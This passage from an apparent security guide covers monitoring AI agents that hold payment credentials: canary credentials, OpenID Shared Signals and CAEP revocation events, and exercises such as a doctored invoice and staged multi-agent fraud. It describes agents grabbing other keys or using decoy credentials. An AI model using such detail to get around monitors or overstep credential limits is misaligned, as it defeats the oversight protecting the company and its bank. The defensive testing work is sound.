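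The draft includes canaries, mismatch checks and cross-agent correlation, but describes each in only a sentence or two and reports no tests. Hartman wrote it alone, and it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement that also hides the underlying tokens from agents and adds revocation that cascades through a delegation chain.

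### Telling other services about a revocation

A broker can stop issuing tokens at once, but the invoice agent may still have open sessions at the mail service, the supplier database and the bank. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines a common way to warn these services. The sender creates a message called a security event token, which identifies the sender, the subject and what has happened. The sender pushes the token to each service, or the services collect it at intervals. The subject can be a user, a session or an application, and the standard covers "robotic principals" as well as people.

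The sender can give several messages the same identifier to show that they have the same cause. For example, if a canary alarm leads to a cancelled session and a replaced key, investigators at another service can see that the two events are related.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the events. One reports that the sender has revoked a session, and another that a credential has changed. A third gives a subject's risk level as low, medium or high, which is useful when the evidence is inconclusive. After the mismatch and correlation alarms, the company could report a medium risk, and the bank could ask for a person's approval before the agent's next payment. After a canary alarm from an unknown address, the company could revoke the session.

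Sending a message doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. Under the framework, the parties decide whether the receiver must enforce an event or can treat it as information only. The stricter draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires services that receive a revocation to enforce it "without undue delay" and stop using stored approvals, but it sets no limit in seconds. The company should therefore agree a limit with its bank and measure actual delays against it.

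The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both specifications as final in September 2025. Its *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) lists the minimum features that services need to exchange these events. The company still has to check that each of its suppliers supports them, since a service that doesn't will keep the agent's session open.

### Planned exercises

The easiest exercise is to use each canary on purpose and record when the alarm arrives, when someone reads it, and when each service first refuses the agent. The company can then send a test mailbox a doctored invoice that lists a bank account the company controls, and stage the four-agent fraud with an invented supplier. The staged fraud is worth the effort because no published test shows whether a correlation detector would catch it.

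Staged attacks measure recall. To measure false alarms, the company should give harmless agents ordinary work near canary credentials. Some of the tasks should be set up to fail, for example because a key has expired or a payment exceeds the limit, since an agent is most likely to look for another key when its own fails. Staff should record separately whether an agent read a canary, quoted it or tried to use it.

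*AgentLSD* (2026), a test bed for AI security agents, offers a model for these records. It logs each contact with a honeytoken alongside events such as an agent turning towards a false goal. But its agents solve security challenges, so their results can't substitute for results from agents that pay invoices.

These tests need many sessions. If no agent uses a canary in *n* sessions, the true rate of use is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A test of 3,000 sessions can therefore support a rate below 1 in 1,000, but supporting the rate of 1 in 100,000 used to calculate the canary's ratio of 50,000 would take 300,000 sessions. The company's agents run that many in a month, so staff can estimate the rate from ordinary traffic if they investigate every canary alarm and record the cause. They should also count how often two detectors fire on the same harmless session, to check whether multiplying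 the detectors' ratios is justified.

The people who approve agents' requests need testing too. Hartman suggests occasional "challenge approvals", harmless requests that the company presents as suspicious to see whether the approver is paying attention. If someone approves every one within two seconds, the approval step offers little protection. The tests are meant to reveal fatigue, but too many of them would add to it.

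Exercises can also teach staff to dismiss alarms as part of a test, as OpenAI's responders did before the Hugging Face breach. To avoid this, responders can suspend the agent before asking whether an exercise is under way. Whoever runs the exercise should keep a list of the agents, decoys and times involved, so that responders can treat any other alarm as real.
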